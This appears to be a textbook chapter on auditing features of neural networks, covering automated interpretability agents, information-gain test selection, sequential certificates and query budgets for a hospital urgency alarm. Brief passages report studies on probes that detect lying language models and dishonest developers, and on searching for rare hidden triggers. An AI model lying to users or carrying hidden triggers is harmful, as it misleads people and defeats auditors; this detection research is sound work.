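An acquisition rule can rank candidate inputs, but someone has to supply them. For a response curve, the candidates are the 11 levels of urgency, and for a response surface they are combinations of a few measured properties. When the input can be any text, there are too many candidates to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. An auditor who doubts that her feature tracks urgency also can't find the rival explanations by varying a number, because the feature might respond to medical words, exclamation marks or something she hasn't thought of.

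A language model can help with both problems. Given the examples that activate a feature most strongly, it can write several descriptions that would each explain them, then write texts for which those descriptions predict different activations. Researchers have built agents that do this in a loop, with a language model running a test, reading the activations and choosing what to try next.

### Early agents: MAIA and FIND

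*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a system that used GPT-4V to study units of image models. GPT-4V, which accepts images as well as text, wrote short Python programs that combined a set of tools. With these tools, MAIA could look up the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, generate new images from a prompt, edit images, and measure the unit's activation on the new or edited images. It often started with the 15 images, generated a hypothesis about what they had in common, and tested it on new or edited ones.

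The team ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three image models and compared it with MILAN, which describes a unit from the images that activate it most, without running experiments. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations on new images better than MILAN's in all three models, and often as well as those of human experts who used the same tools. On 85 artificial units with known triggers, human judges preferred MAIA's description over MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and over the experts' in 53%. Later work has kept MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built on its tools with newer models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label features, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds.

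MAIA also helped improve a classifier's accuracy when the backgrounds in its test images changed. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and tested it on new pairings of breed and background. With all 512 units of its final layer, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time. MAIA examined 50 of those units and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only these 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for one that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method using the same training data.

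Nobody knows for certain what a real unit responds to, so *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 2,000 functions with known rules. Some do arithmetic, some alter strings, and some score how closely a word relates to a concept, much as a feature might. A GPT-4 agent that chose its own inputs failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions.

On the concept functions, the agent succeeded 56% of the time when it chose every input. It succeeded 89% of the time when it received ten examples, two of them related to the concept, whether or not it also ran experiments. The agent tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnology. Experiments were more useful for functions such as mapping a country to its capital, where the agent succeeded 74% of the time with examples alone, 78% with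 experiments alone and 92% with both. An auditor should therefore start by giving the agent real examples that activate the feature.

The agent also missed local exceptions, such as when a function returned a country's capital unless the country was in Asia. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can infer little about current agents from the 48%. But any agent that tries only a few inputs can miss a rare exception, just as a small random sample can.

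### SAGE: four roles in a loop

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the idea to autoencoder and transcoder features in language models. They divided the work into four roles, all of which GPT-5 played:

1. The explainer reads the ten texts that most strongly activate the feature and writes four rival descriptions.
2. For each description, the designer writes a text that should activate the feature if the description is right.
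3. The analyzer compares the measured activations with that prediction.
4. The reviewer accepts the description, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and asks for a different test.

The loop ends when the reviewer has accepted or rejected every description, or when the turns run out. If several descriptions survive, the final description combines them.

In one case, the starting description was "English negative contractions", such as "don't" and "won't". The feature did not respond to either word, and SAGE narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

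Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten features in each of four layers of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B, comparing its descriptions with the automatically written ones on the website Neuronpedia. They had a language model write new sentences from each description and counted how many activated the feature to at least half of its previous maximum. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share was 30% for Neuronpedia and 59% for SAGE. They also had a model use each description to predict activations in texts that neither method had seen. The correlation with the true activations was 0.64 for Neuronpedia and 0.71 for SAGE. The larger gain was in writing texts that activate the feature, which SAGE also does repeatedly in its loop. The smaller gain, in predicting activations, is more relevant to an alarm that has to work on other people's texts.

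### DAFI: what fires a feature and what it does

DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), writes three descriptions of each feature: one of what activates it, one of what it does to the model's output, and one of how the two are connected.

To test the input description, DAFI writes texts that should fire the feature and closely related texts that shouldn't. If a share $a$ of the first group fires and a share $b$ of the second stays silent, the Input score is

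$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A description scores zero if it is so broad that every near miss also activates the feature. To test the output description, DAFI strengthens the feature inside the running network and records which next words become more or less likely. A language model then rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5. The agent revises whichever part failed and repeats the tests, for up to ten rounds.

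On 100 autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI had an Input score of 91.4% and used slightly fewer tokens than SAGE, which scored 78.3%. DAFI's descriptions scored 82.1% before any refinement, so the refinement loop added about nine points. DAFI's Output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a simpler method that describes the words an intervention promotes. The simpler method used less than 1% as many tokens, although DAFI's total covers all three descriptions.

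DAFI also saves notes on revisions that worked. After it collected notes from 120 features, the share of new features that passed all its tests rose from 58% to 92%. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 features. Notes from Gemma also raised the Input score on 100 features of Qwen3-1.7B from 75.3% to 80.5%. An auditor examining many features could similarly reuse what she learned from the first few.

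Of the 215 features whose input and output descriptions both held up, only 29% had the same meaning in both descriptions. In another 64%, the meanings differed but were related. For example, one feature fires on mentions of tourism, and strengthening it promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Only the input description matters for the hospital's alarm.

### Judgement or calculation

In all of these systems, the language model chooses the next test by judgement. None of them calculates how much information each candidate test is expected to provide. Two experiments with guessing games suggest that choosing this way wastes tests.

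*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) used Zendo, a game in which a player arranges coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. GPT-4 Turbo proposed possible rules. After seven experiments, the system judged whether each of eight new arrangements followed the hidden rule. It scored 4.72 out of 8 when the model chose its own experiments, little better than guessing, and 5.84 when the experiments were random. It scored 6.55 when the model proposed ten experiments and the system ran the one it calculated to have the highest expected information gain.

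Ten random proposals, ranked the same way, also gave 6.55, so the benefit came from the ranking calculation rather than the model's ideas. Although a simple program can produce random block arrangements, random texts are useless, so an auditor still needs a model to propose texts.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Twenty Questions. GPT-4o identified the animal in 45% of games when it asked questions without comparing candidates, and in 70% when it picked the question it judged most informative from several candidates. Choosing among the same kind of candidates by calculating their expected information gain raised this to 93%. Newer models may have better judgement, but the calculation takes little extra work once the model has supplied the predictions.

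### A worked case: three rival descriptions

Suppose the auditor's language model has read the strongest examples of the urgency feature and suggested three explanations. The feature may respond to urgency, to medical words or to exclamation marks. She gives these probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model then writes four candidate messages:

- A: "Severe chest pain, short of breath, please help!"
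- B: "Dad has gone grey and won't wake up"
- C: "Can I get a copy of my cholesterol results?"
- D: "Felt funny after the tablets again"

For each message, she needs the chance that the feature fires under each description. She allows for a 10% error, and uses 50% where a description makes no clear prediction. For example, it is unclear whether message D is urgent and whether "tablets" counts as a medical word.

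The expected gain is again her uncertainty about the result minus the part that would remain if she knew the right description.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing if urgency | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Firing if medical words | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Firing if exclamation marks | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about the result, in bits | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Expected gain, in bits | 0 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

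She should run B. Message A can't help her choose between the three descriptions because they all predict the same result for it, even though it looks like an obvious test of an urgency feature. The result for D is almost as hard to predict as the result for B, but knowing the right description would hardly make it easier to predict.

If the feature fires on B, the probabilities become 90%, 6% and 4%. If it does not fire, they become 10%, 54% and 36%, and C is the best next message, with an expected gain of 0.53 bits. At the start, a message opposite to B, such as "My haemoglobin is back to normal, thank you!", is just as informative as B. It has medical words and an exclamation mark but no urgency. She should run messages of both kinds, since the feature may fire on any single message for a reason specific to that message.

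With only four messages, the nurse could run them all, because each takes one forward pass. The ranking saves work when the model has written 200 candidate messages and she has time to check 20.

### Evidence from ATLAS

The most direct evidence that it helps to choose experiments on which theories disagree comes from cognitive science. In *ATLAS* (Active Theory Learning for Automated Science), Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how simulated agents learn from rewards. An agent repeatedly chose between options, and an experiment was a schedule of which options would give a reward at each step.

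ATLAS starts from two random experiments and fits many small neural networks to the results, some simpler than others. It keeps a few that predict well and treats them as rival theories. It then searches for the schedule with the largest average disagreement,

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \left(\ell_{ii} - \ell_{ij}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of theories and $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log probability that theory $j$ gives to data simulated from theory $i$. The score is high when each theory finds its own predictions much more probable than its rivals do. After running the best schedule, ATLAS fits new theories and repeats the process. The formula gives all pairs of theories equal weight, so in the table it would rank B and C equally.

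Éltető and colleagues tested two kinds of learning agent. After 100 experiments, ATLAS had recovered the correct structure of both in all eight runs. Random schedules took 1,000 experiments to do so. A type of schedule that experts commonly use also took 1,000 for one agent, and did not reliably recover the other. By the team's other measures, ATLAS needed roughly five to ten times fewer experiments than random selection.

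An auditor shouldn't expect the same saving, because a short list of sentences may not contain the true description of a feature, whereas the networks in ATLAS were flexible enough to represent the true agents. Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments did better than chosen ones because the theories behind the choices were wrong.

### Tests that can only confirm

SAGE's designer writes texts that should make the feature fire. These tests can show that a description is too broad, as with the contractions, but not that it is too narrow. If the urgency feature fires on every kind of emergency, the description "medical emergencies" will pass any number of these tests, and the hospital will get unexpected alarms about events such as a burst pipe.

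The remedy is to require texts that narrowly fail to match the description, on which the feature should not activate. SAGE's reviewer can request such texts, and DAFI includes them in its score. Unrelated inputs are less useful. In MAIA's evaluation, for example, the neutral images for a unit described as responding to masks could include a red bus, and testing a red bus would hardly ever reveal that the unit also responds to faces.

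Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each description of a feature with 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. Their agent revised descriptions up to four times, mostly for features of Gemma 2 models. A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because with four revised descriptions and one original, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, one original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, and the revisions added that the texts were in informal French.

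### Texts unlike the patients' messages

SAGE's instructions specify follow-up tests of 3 to 10 words. DAFI can also skip the search through a large corpus by putting each token of the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. This processes 87% fewer tokens for a single feature, and the final Input score was 88.5%, compared with 91.4% with the corpus search. Short tests suit features that respond to particular words, but they don't show whether a feature that fires on "I can't breathe" also fires when a patient writes the same sentence after 200 words about a parking fine.

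The auditor can have the language model search real messages instead of writing new ones. The model labels each message with what the three descriptions predict, and she tests the messages where the predictions differ. Suppose 5% of 2,000 messages are urgent, and a quarter of the urgent ones contain neither medical words nor exclamation marks. The model should find about 25 messages like B. If no real message has the combination she needs, the model can create it by changing a real message as little as possible. She has to check the edited message, as she would a newly written one. For example, MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to follow instructions, and Rott Shaham and colleagues had the agent ask for replacements rather than removals.

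She should also keep these tests out of any estimate of how often the feature fires. Importance weights can't correct for them, since nobody knows how likely the model was to write or pick a given message. For that estimate she needs a random sample set aside.

### When the true description is missing

If the feature responds to mentions of family members, it fires on B because of the word "Dad", and the probability that "urgency" is the right description rises to 90%. Further tests may not correct this. Suppose that after eight messages, "urgency" has predicted five results correctly and each of its rivals four. Its probability is still 90%, despite three wrong predictions, because the calculation only compares the descriptions on the list.

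A simple safeguard is to add "none of these" to the list, with a prior of 10% and the assumption that, if it is true, the feature has a 50% chance of firing on any message. After the same eight results, "none of these" has a probability of 57% and urgency has 39%, so the auditor knows she needs new descriptions.

Asking a language model for more descriptions at the start may not help much. When Han and colleagues raised the number of initial descriptions from 5 to 15, SAGE's predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 to 0.667, and many of the extra descriptions were redundant. Asking again once there are surprising results to explain is better. The Zendo system had the language model rewrite the worst rules after every experiment and kept the best ones unchanged.

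New descriptions also have to fit the earlier results, which language models tend to fail to take into account. Choudhury and colleagues checked every new guess against all the previous answers and discarded those that didn't fit. Without this step, GPT-4o's success rate in the animal game dropped from 93% to 25%. Features are noisier than answers about animals, so an auditor should discard a description only after several contradictions.

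### When one model writes and grades the tests

Running the network shows whether the feature fired, but someone still has to judge whether each message is urgent. A model that has just tried to write an urgent message is a poor choice for this. If it wrongly treats all complaints about medication as urgent, it will write such complaints and then count a miss whenever the feature doesn't fire on them. This is another reason for the nurse to score new messages without knowing their intended urgency. MAIA used a weaker version of this safeguard, in which a new instance of GPT-4V described the images without seeing the history of the experiment.

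Liu and colleagues checked DAFI's grades because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had both written and judged the descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass-or-fail decisions matched 87% of DeepSeek's on output descriptions and 80% on the connection between input and output. Two researchers also rated the connection for 40 features, and their ratings matched 95% and 92.5% of DeepSeek's decisions. These checks don't cover the Input score, which depends on the model's choice of test texts.

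A loop that keeps its best-scoring round will tend to overestimate that round's accuracy, even with an unbiased grader. Suppose an agent writes ten descriptions that are each right on 80% of texts, and grades each one on a separate set of 20 tests. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average, by luck. DAFI refines its descriptions against the same Input score that Liu and colleagues report, so luck could explain some of its nine-point gain. The auditor should grade the final description on new texts that were not used to choose it, preferably from a different writer.

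Comparing an agent's answer with a published human analysis does not reliably show whether the answer is correct. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the agent may have memorised the analysis, and the analysis may be incomplete.

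## Setting the query budget and deciding when to stop

Before the nurse starts scoring, the hospital will want to know how much of her time the audit will take. This depends on what the auditor wants to report. Simple formulas give the minimum number of queries needed to measure a threshold, rule out a high miss rate, or show that a firing rate exceeds a given value, but real audits usually need more.

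### Three sample sizes

A query at the threshold has a Fisher information of $k^2/4$, so the standard error of the threshold after $n$ such queries is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2}{k\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the urgency feature, with a $k$ of 1.5, 28 messages give a 95% interval of about half a point on either side of the estimate. Halving the interval takes four times as many messages, as does keeping the same interval when the curve is half as steep.

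This assumes that she knows the slope and roughly where the threshold is. If she also has to estimate the slope and splits her messages between levels 5 and 7, she needs 48 messages instead of 28. Spreading the messages evenly over the whole scale multiplies the number she needs by $W/4$, which is just under four. To measure the difference between the thresholds for plain prose and the web form with the same precision, she needs twice as many messages in each format, or 112 in total instead of 28.

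Suppose the hospital instead wants to be sure that the feature misses fewer than 1% of messages about chest pain. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ random messages would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. If the feature fires on all of 299 random messages about chest pain, she can rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The messages have to be a random sample of what patients send.

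A good feature can easily fail this test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one miss in 299 messages is 78%, and even at 0.1% it is 26%. She can decide beforehand to allow one miss, but then she needs 473 messages.

Finally, she may want to show that the feature fires on more than 90% of clear emergencies. The team behind *The price of knowing how a network computes* derived the minimum number of queries for claims of this kind. They consider certificates, which are stopping rules that let an experimenter assert a claim and are wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, whenever she stops. Any certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, if it is true, needs on average at least

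$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

queries. $D^*$ is the information distance from the truth to the nearest case in which the claim is false. For a true firing rate $p$ and a bar $\tau$, the nearest such case is a rate of exactly $\tau$, and

$$D^* = p\,\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

She compares the probability of her results under the true rate with their probability under a rate of $\tau$. Each query raises the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second by $D^*$ on average. If she wants at most a 5% chance of asserting a false claim, this logarithm has to reach about $\log 20$, or 3.0.

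| True firing rate | 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum queries, for a bar of 90% and $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 42 | 58 | 180 | 1,260 | 5,200 | 21,000 |

When the true rate is close to the bar, $D^*$ is approximately $(p-\tau)^2/[2\tau(1-\tau)]$, so halving the gap between them quadruples the number of queries needed. If the true rate equals the bar, $D^*$ is zero, and no number of queries is enough. For a bar of 99% and a feature that never misses, the exact formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to the 299 messages about chest pain. If the feature misses 0.5% of these messages, she needs at least 1,900.

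The same argument applies when her budget is fixed. If she has 500 queries and the feature fires on 91% of clear emergencies, no valid test has more than a 28% chance of confirming that the rate is above 90%.

### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

Suppose the auditor plans to test 299 messages, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 473 because a test of that size allows one miss. Each test by itself has an error rate just under 5%. But if the true miss rate is 1%, she now has two ways of reaching the wrong conclusion, with a combined probability of 7.6%.

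Checking the results more often raises the false positive rate. For an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks raise it to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an experimenter who checks continuously and stops as soon as the result is significant is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis. Auditors are likely to make this mistake because they watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when the results look good.

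Certificates avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. To show that the feature fires on more than 90% of clear emergencies, the auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the rate is 95%. Each time the feature fires, she multiplies her capital by $0.95/0.90 = 1.056$. Each time it doesn't, she multiplies by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. If the true rate is 90%, her expected capital stays at 1, because $0.9 \times 1.056 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$, and if the rate is lower, it shrinks. In either case, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of her capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every message and stop as soon as her capital reaches 20.

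With no misses, her capital reaches 20 after 56 messages, and it takes about 13 more firings to make up for each miss. If the true rate is 95%, her capital grows at the fastest possible rate, and she needs about 180 messages on average. But if the true rate is 91%, this bet loses money in the long run, even though the claim is true. She should spread her capital over several bets or adjust the bet as results come in. Both approaches are valid as long as she places each bet before she sees the result.

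*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how many queries this takes. One experiment compressed a small network that reads handwritten digits, made matching changes to the internal values of the original and compressed networks, and tested whether they still gave the same answers. One compressed version agreed with the original in 98.4% of tests. The betting method needed 93 tests to certify that the agreement rate was above 90% and 342 to certify that it was above 95%. The price law gives minimums of 51 and 183. Another version, with 92.9% agreement, took 1,813 tests to certify above 90%, about three times the minimum of 582. An older method, which uses only the number of tests and the range of possible scores, needed 1,219 and 9,849 tests to certify the first version at the same two thresholds, and 10,000 tests were not enough to certify the second above 90%.

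Choosing the tests adaptively did not help. To certify that a version with about 92% agreement was above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests over five runs, compared with 1,708 for a fixed rule that favoured influential units and 3,800 for a rule that targeted earlier failures. Random sampling also needed fewer tests to show that a poor version was below 70%, with a median of 88 against 118 for the rule that targeted failures. Importance weights kept all these estimates unbiased but added noise. The 40-fold saving of Oikarinen and colleagues came partly from the rarity of many concepts. Choosing tests helps the auditor much less when she is testing a common outcome on messages that are all clear emergencies. She should choose queries adaptively to find the threshold, but sample at random to certify a rate.

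A search for failures needs a different stopping rule. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs and on which performance falls below a set threshold. The auditor bets against the group she suspects and can stop as soon as her capital reaches 20. In simulations, an auditor who knew where the failure was needed about 15 to 25 observations. But to conclude that her search will not find a failure mode, she has to set a budget in advance and use all of it. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, since the search might still succeed.

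A pass is also weak evidence if the search was poor. In the same simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor that wasn't told the categories still concentrated on those with low accuracy.

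### How well the price law predicts real audits

*The price of knowing how a network computes* tested the law on circuits, here meaning small sets of attention heads that carry an answer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each query consisted of running a model on two prompts with different correct answers, copying the outputs of the chosen heads from one run into the other, and recording whether the model switched its answer. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

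They audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: working out which of two people receives something, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of attention heads, estimated the success rates in a pilot, and registered each claim with a predicted range for the number of live queries before running any. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 live queries for each. The number of queries fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, although they had set the ranges to contain only 80%. Each certified set also met its threshold on a new sample of prompts.

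The number of queries needed varied roughly as the law predicts. With a threshold of 90%, a set that worked on 97.3% of the new prompts took 100 queries, and one that worked on 90.7% took 14,093, close to the predicted 15,414. Some predictions were far off. For example, one claim took 11,794 queries instead of the predicted 3,053.

The result of 220 out of 223 is less impressive than it sounds, because the team registered only claims that the pilot already suggested were true. The search and the pilot used 8 million interventions on stored activations, compared with 340,000 live queries for the certificates. An auditor whose queries take a nurse's time can't run a pilot of that size.

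The researchers also simulated audits on models for which they had calculated the correct answers. They compared certificates with the usual practice of estimating success rates from a batch of prompts and checking whether any set of heads meets the threshold. In six GPT-2 family models with 100 prompts, the usual practice confirmed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time. Picking the best of many sets makes this error more likely. The certificates confirmed no such claim in 3,600 audits.

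In another set of simulations, on ten training runs of the model Pythia-160m, certifying a true claim took a median of 2.3 times the minimum number of queries. The 1% of claims with the highest minimums accounted for 54% of the sum of all the minimums. This unevenness follows from the formula for $D^*$. If true rates are spread evenly just above the bar, the share of claims within a small gap of it is proportional to the gap, while the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the gap. The share of claims left unresolved then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times as many queries.

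The number of queries needed also depends on the form of the claim. "Some set of at most three heads is enough" is an existence claim, whereas "no smaller set is enough" is a universal one. In one model with 336 heads, certifying that three heads were enough for recalling capitals took 100 queries, while ruling out each head on its own took 800 and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took about 114,000. Each pair needed only about two queries because most pairs fail immediately, and a pair that worked on 90% of prompts would have only a 1% probability of failing twice in a row.

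An auditor choosing among 100 candidate features would see the same difference. If one fires on 95% of clear emergencies, she can prove that at least one exceeds 90% with about 455 queries on that feature, plus the queries needed to find it. This is more than 180 because she has to allow for the chance that any of the 100 features could pass by luck. If all 100 fire on 80%, proving that none exceeds 90% takes at least 67 queries per feature, or about 6,700 in all, although in this case she can reuse the nurse's scores for every feature.

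### From circuits to response curves

The researchers note that sparse features could also be candidates, since a certificate needs only a series of outcomes. They did not test any, so applying the law to an autoencoder unit or a response curve is an inference.

The same mathematics applies directly to a claim about a firing rate. The auditor can also turn some claims about a curve into claims about a rate, without assuming that the curve is S-shaped. If the firing rate never falls as urgency rises, then "the threshold is below 6.5" means the same as "the feature fires on more than half of the messages at level 6.5". With a threshold of 6 and a $k$ of 1.5, the feature fires on 68% of those messages, so certifying the claim takes at least 46 queries.

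She has to draw each message at random from the pool. If she runs ten messages from one template in a row, the first few results help predict the rest, and her bets are no longer fair. We don't know whether a small pilot can predict the number of queries needed for features as well as a large pilot did for circuits.

### A plan for many features

Now suppose the auditor has 100 features that track different properties. She wants to certify that each fires on more than 90% of clear cases, and every query requires a rating.

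She can start with a pilot of 50 clear cases per feature. For a feature with a true rate of 95%, the pilot's standard error is 3 percentage points, so she might estimate the rate at 92% or 98%, and the minimum number of queries at 1,260 or 58. This is precise enough to separate features that need few queries from those that need many. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, she would need 475 cases, more than the certificate is likely to take. With a single feature, she should therefore skip the pilot, start the certificate and set a limit on the number of queries. She can count the pilot's results towards the certificate only if she fixed the claim before the pilot.

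Next, she predicts how many queries each certificate will need. For the table, she assumes that the pilot sorted the features correctly and allows twice the minimum number of queries, in line with the simulated audits.

| Firing rate on clear cases | 98% | 95% | 92% | 90.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Queries per feature | 117 | 359 | 2,530 | 42,500 |
| Queries in total | 4,700 | 10,800 | 50,600 | 425,000 |

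With 16,000 ratings, she can expect to settle most of the first 70 features. Certifying all 100 would take about 491,000 ratings, 87% of them for the last ten features. She can certify the most features by starting with those that need the fewest ratings, but the hospital may care most about one that needs many. In that case, she should rank the features by their importance divided by the predicted number of ratings they need.

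Queries for a single feature can also use different amounts of resources, and the price law still holds if she measures $D^*$ per unit of resources used. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) compares rules for choosing among such queries. Its default is to run the query that uses the fewest resources among those on which the remaining candidate models disagree, and an alternative is to maximise the information per unit of resources. Under either rule, she should run a forward pass on a message she has already scored before asking for a new rating, if that pass can separate two descriptions.

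With 100 claims and a 5% risk for each, a few certificates may be wrong. If she wants at most a 5% chance of any error, her capital must reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.5 times as many queries. A milder standard limits the expected share of false claims among those she certifies. For the 220 circuit certificates, that expected share was at most 5.1%.

The same problem comes up when a language model keeps rewriting a description until it passes. The experimenter can handle this by testing each new description only on results collected after it was written, and requiring a capital of $20j(j+1)$ for the $j$-th one to pass. The total risk of passing a false description then stays below 5%, however many the model writes. The fifth description needs a capital of 600, which takes about twice as many queries as a capital of 20.

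She should report the features she did not settle, with the number of queries she spent on each and an interval for its firing rate. A feature that was not certified may still have a rate of 90% or higher. She may also be able to certify a lower bar. For each feature with a rate of 90.5%, showing that the rate exceeds 85% takes at least 224 queries instead of 21,000. If she tracks her capital against every possible bar at once, she gets an interval that stays valid whenever she stops, and she can report its lower end without further correction.

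### What queries can't replace

So far, the auditor has been able to read the feature's activation. If the hospital bought its model from a company that only lets customers send text and read replies, she might hope to make up for the missing activations with more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when that works. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audits, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it had and how many parameters the probe itself had.

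In the first audit, the probe estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. The classifiers were small networks with five inputs. For the larger probes, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while giving them access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between the groups can be calculated from the classifier's outputs alone.

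In the second case, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe's AUC stayed at chance, about 0.5, however many queries or parameters the probe had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier brought little further improvement.

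In the third, the probe had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The four models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the lies came mostly from instructions to deceive. The hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. For one of the models, Mistral, however, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

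More data helped less when the probe was tested on kinds of lie that weren't in its training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 for the kind it was trained on and 0.67 for other kinds. When the probe could see hidden layers, adding transcripts lowered the AUC on other kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The probe may have learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who adds more clinicians' notes to an audit of patients' messages runs the same risk.

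These results are about particular probes, and a better probe might do more with the same access. In some cases, though, no method could. *The price of knowing how a network computes* constructs two small networks, one with feedback and one without, that have the same relation between input and output at a certain delay. If an auditor can only set the input and read the output at that delay, $D^*$ is zero, and she can't tell the two apart with any number of queries. By recording one internal unit, she can reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

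### Rare hidden triggers

Suppose the urgency feature works well except that it never fires on a message that mentions one particular drug, and the auditor doesn't know which of 10,000 drugs it is. If the drug appears in one emergency in 100,000, a random sample of 299 emergencies has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The test for a 1% miss rate would still be correct, because the feature does miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, but it would be very unlikely to reveal the trigger.

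Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, proved how many queries such a search takes. Their theorems are about reinforcement-learning policies, which are rules for choosing actions, so applying them to features is again an inference. There are $M$ possible policies, which behave differently only in rare places, and each query can give a revealing answer for at most $b$ of them. To identify the right policy with probability $1-\delta$, an auditor needs at least

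$$n \ge \frac{(1-\delta)M - 1}{b}$$

queries. The proof is short. An uneventful answer rules out at most $b$ candidates and says nothing about which of the others is right, so she has to work through nearly all of them.

If one of 10,000 drugs triggers a feature, testing one drug per message takes about 9,500 queries for a 95% chance of finding it. Listing 20 drugs in each message takes at least 475 queries, plus a few more to identify which of the 20 is responsible. However, such an unusual message may itself change how the feature responds.

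If the trigger only makes firing less likely, the search needs more queries, and their number must grow in proportion to $M/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the information that one query at the right place gives about whether the trigger is there. If the drug lowers the firing rate from 90% to 70%, $\beta$ is 0.116 and $M/\beta$ is about 86,000. The exact number of queries also depends on a constant and on how many false alarms she accepts.

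If the trigger is a single drug, she can test every candidate, because she can insert each name into emergencies that the nurse has already scored and use only forward passes. But if the trigger is a combination of three drugs, there are 167 billion candidates, too many to test one at a time with any feasible query budget.

These limits apply only if each query reveals almost nothing about the other candidates. Shihab and colleagues stress that a large number of possible behaviours doesn't by itself make an audit hard. If drugs similar to the trigger also weaken the response a little, the auditor can use those smaller effects to find it. Their theorems also assume that she can only query the system from outside, so she might do better by examining the network's weights. If neither approach helps, she should report which triggers she searched for, and not claim that there are none.

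### A budget sheet for the urgency feature

The sheet below assumes an inbox of 50,000 messages, of which about 5% are clear emergencies, and a language model that gives every message a rough urgency score.

| Task | Forward passes | Model ratings | Nurse ratings | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run and roughly score the inbox | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Have two nurses score the same 50 texts | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
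| Measure thresholds for plain prose and the web form | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Certify firing on over 90% of clear emergencies | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |
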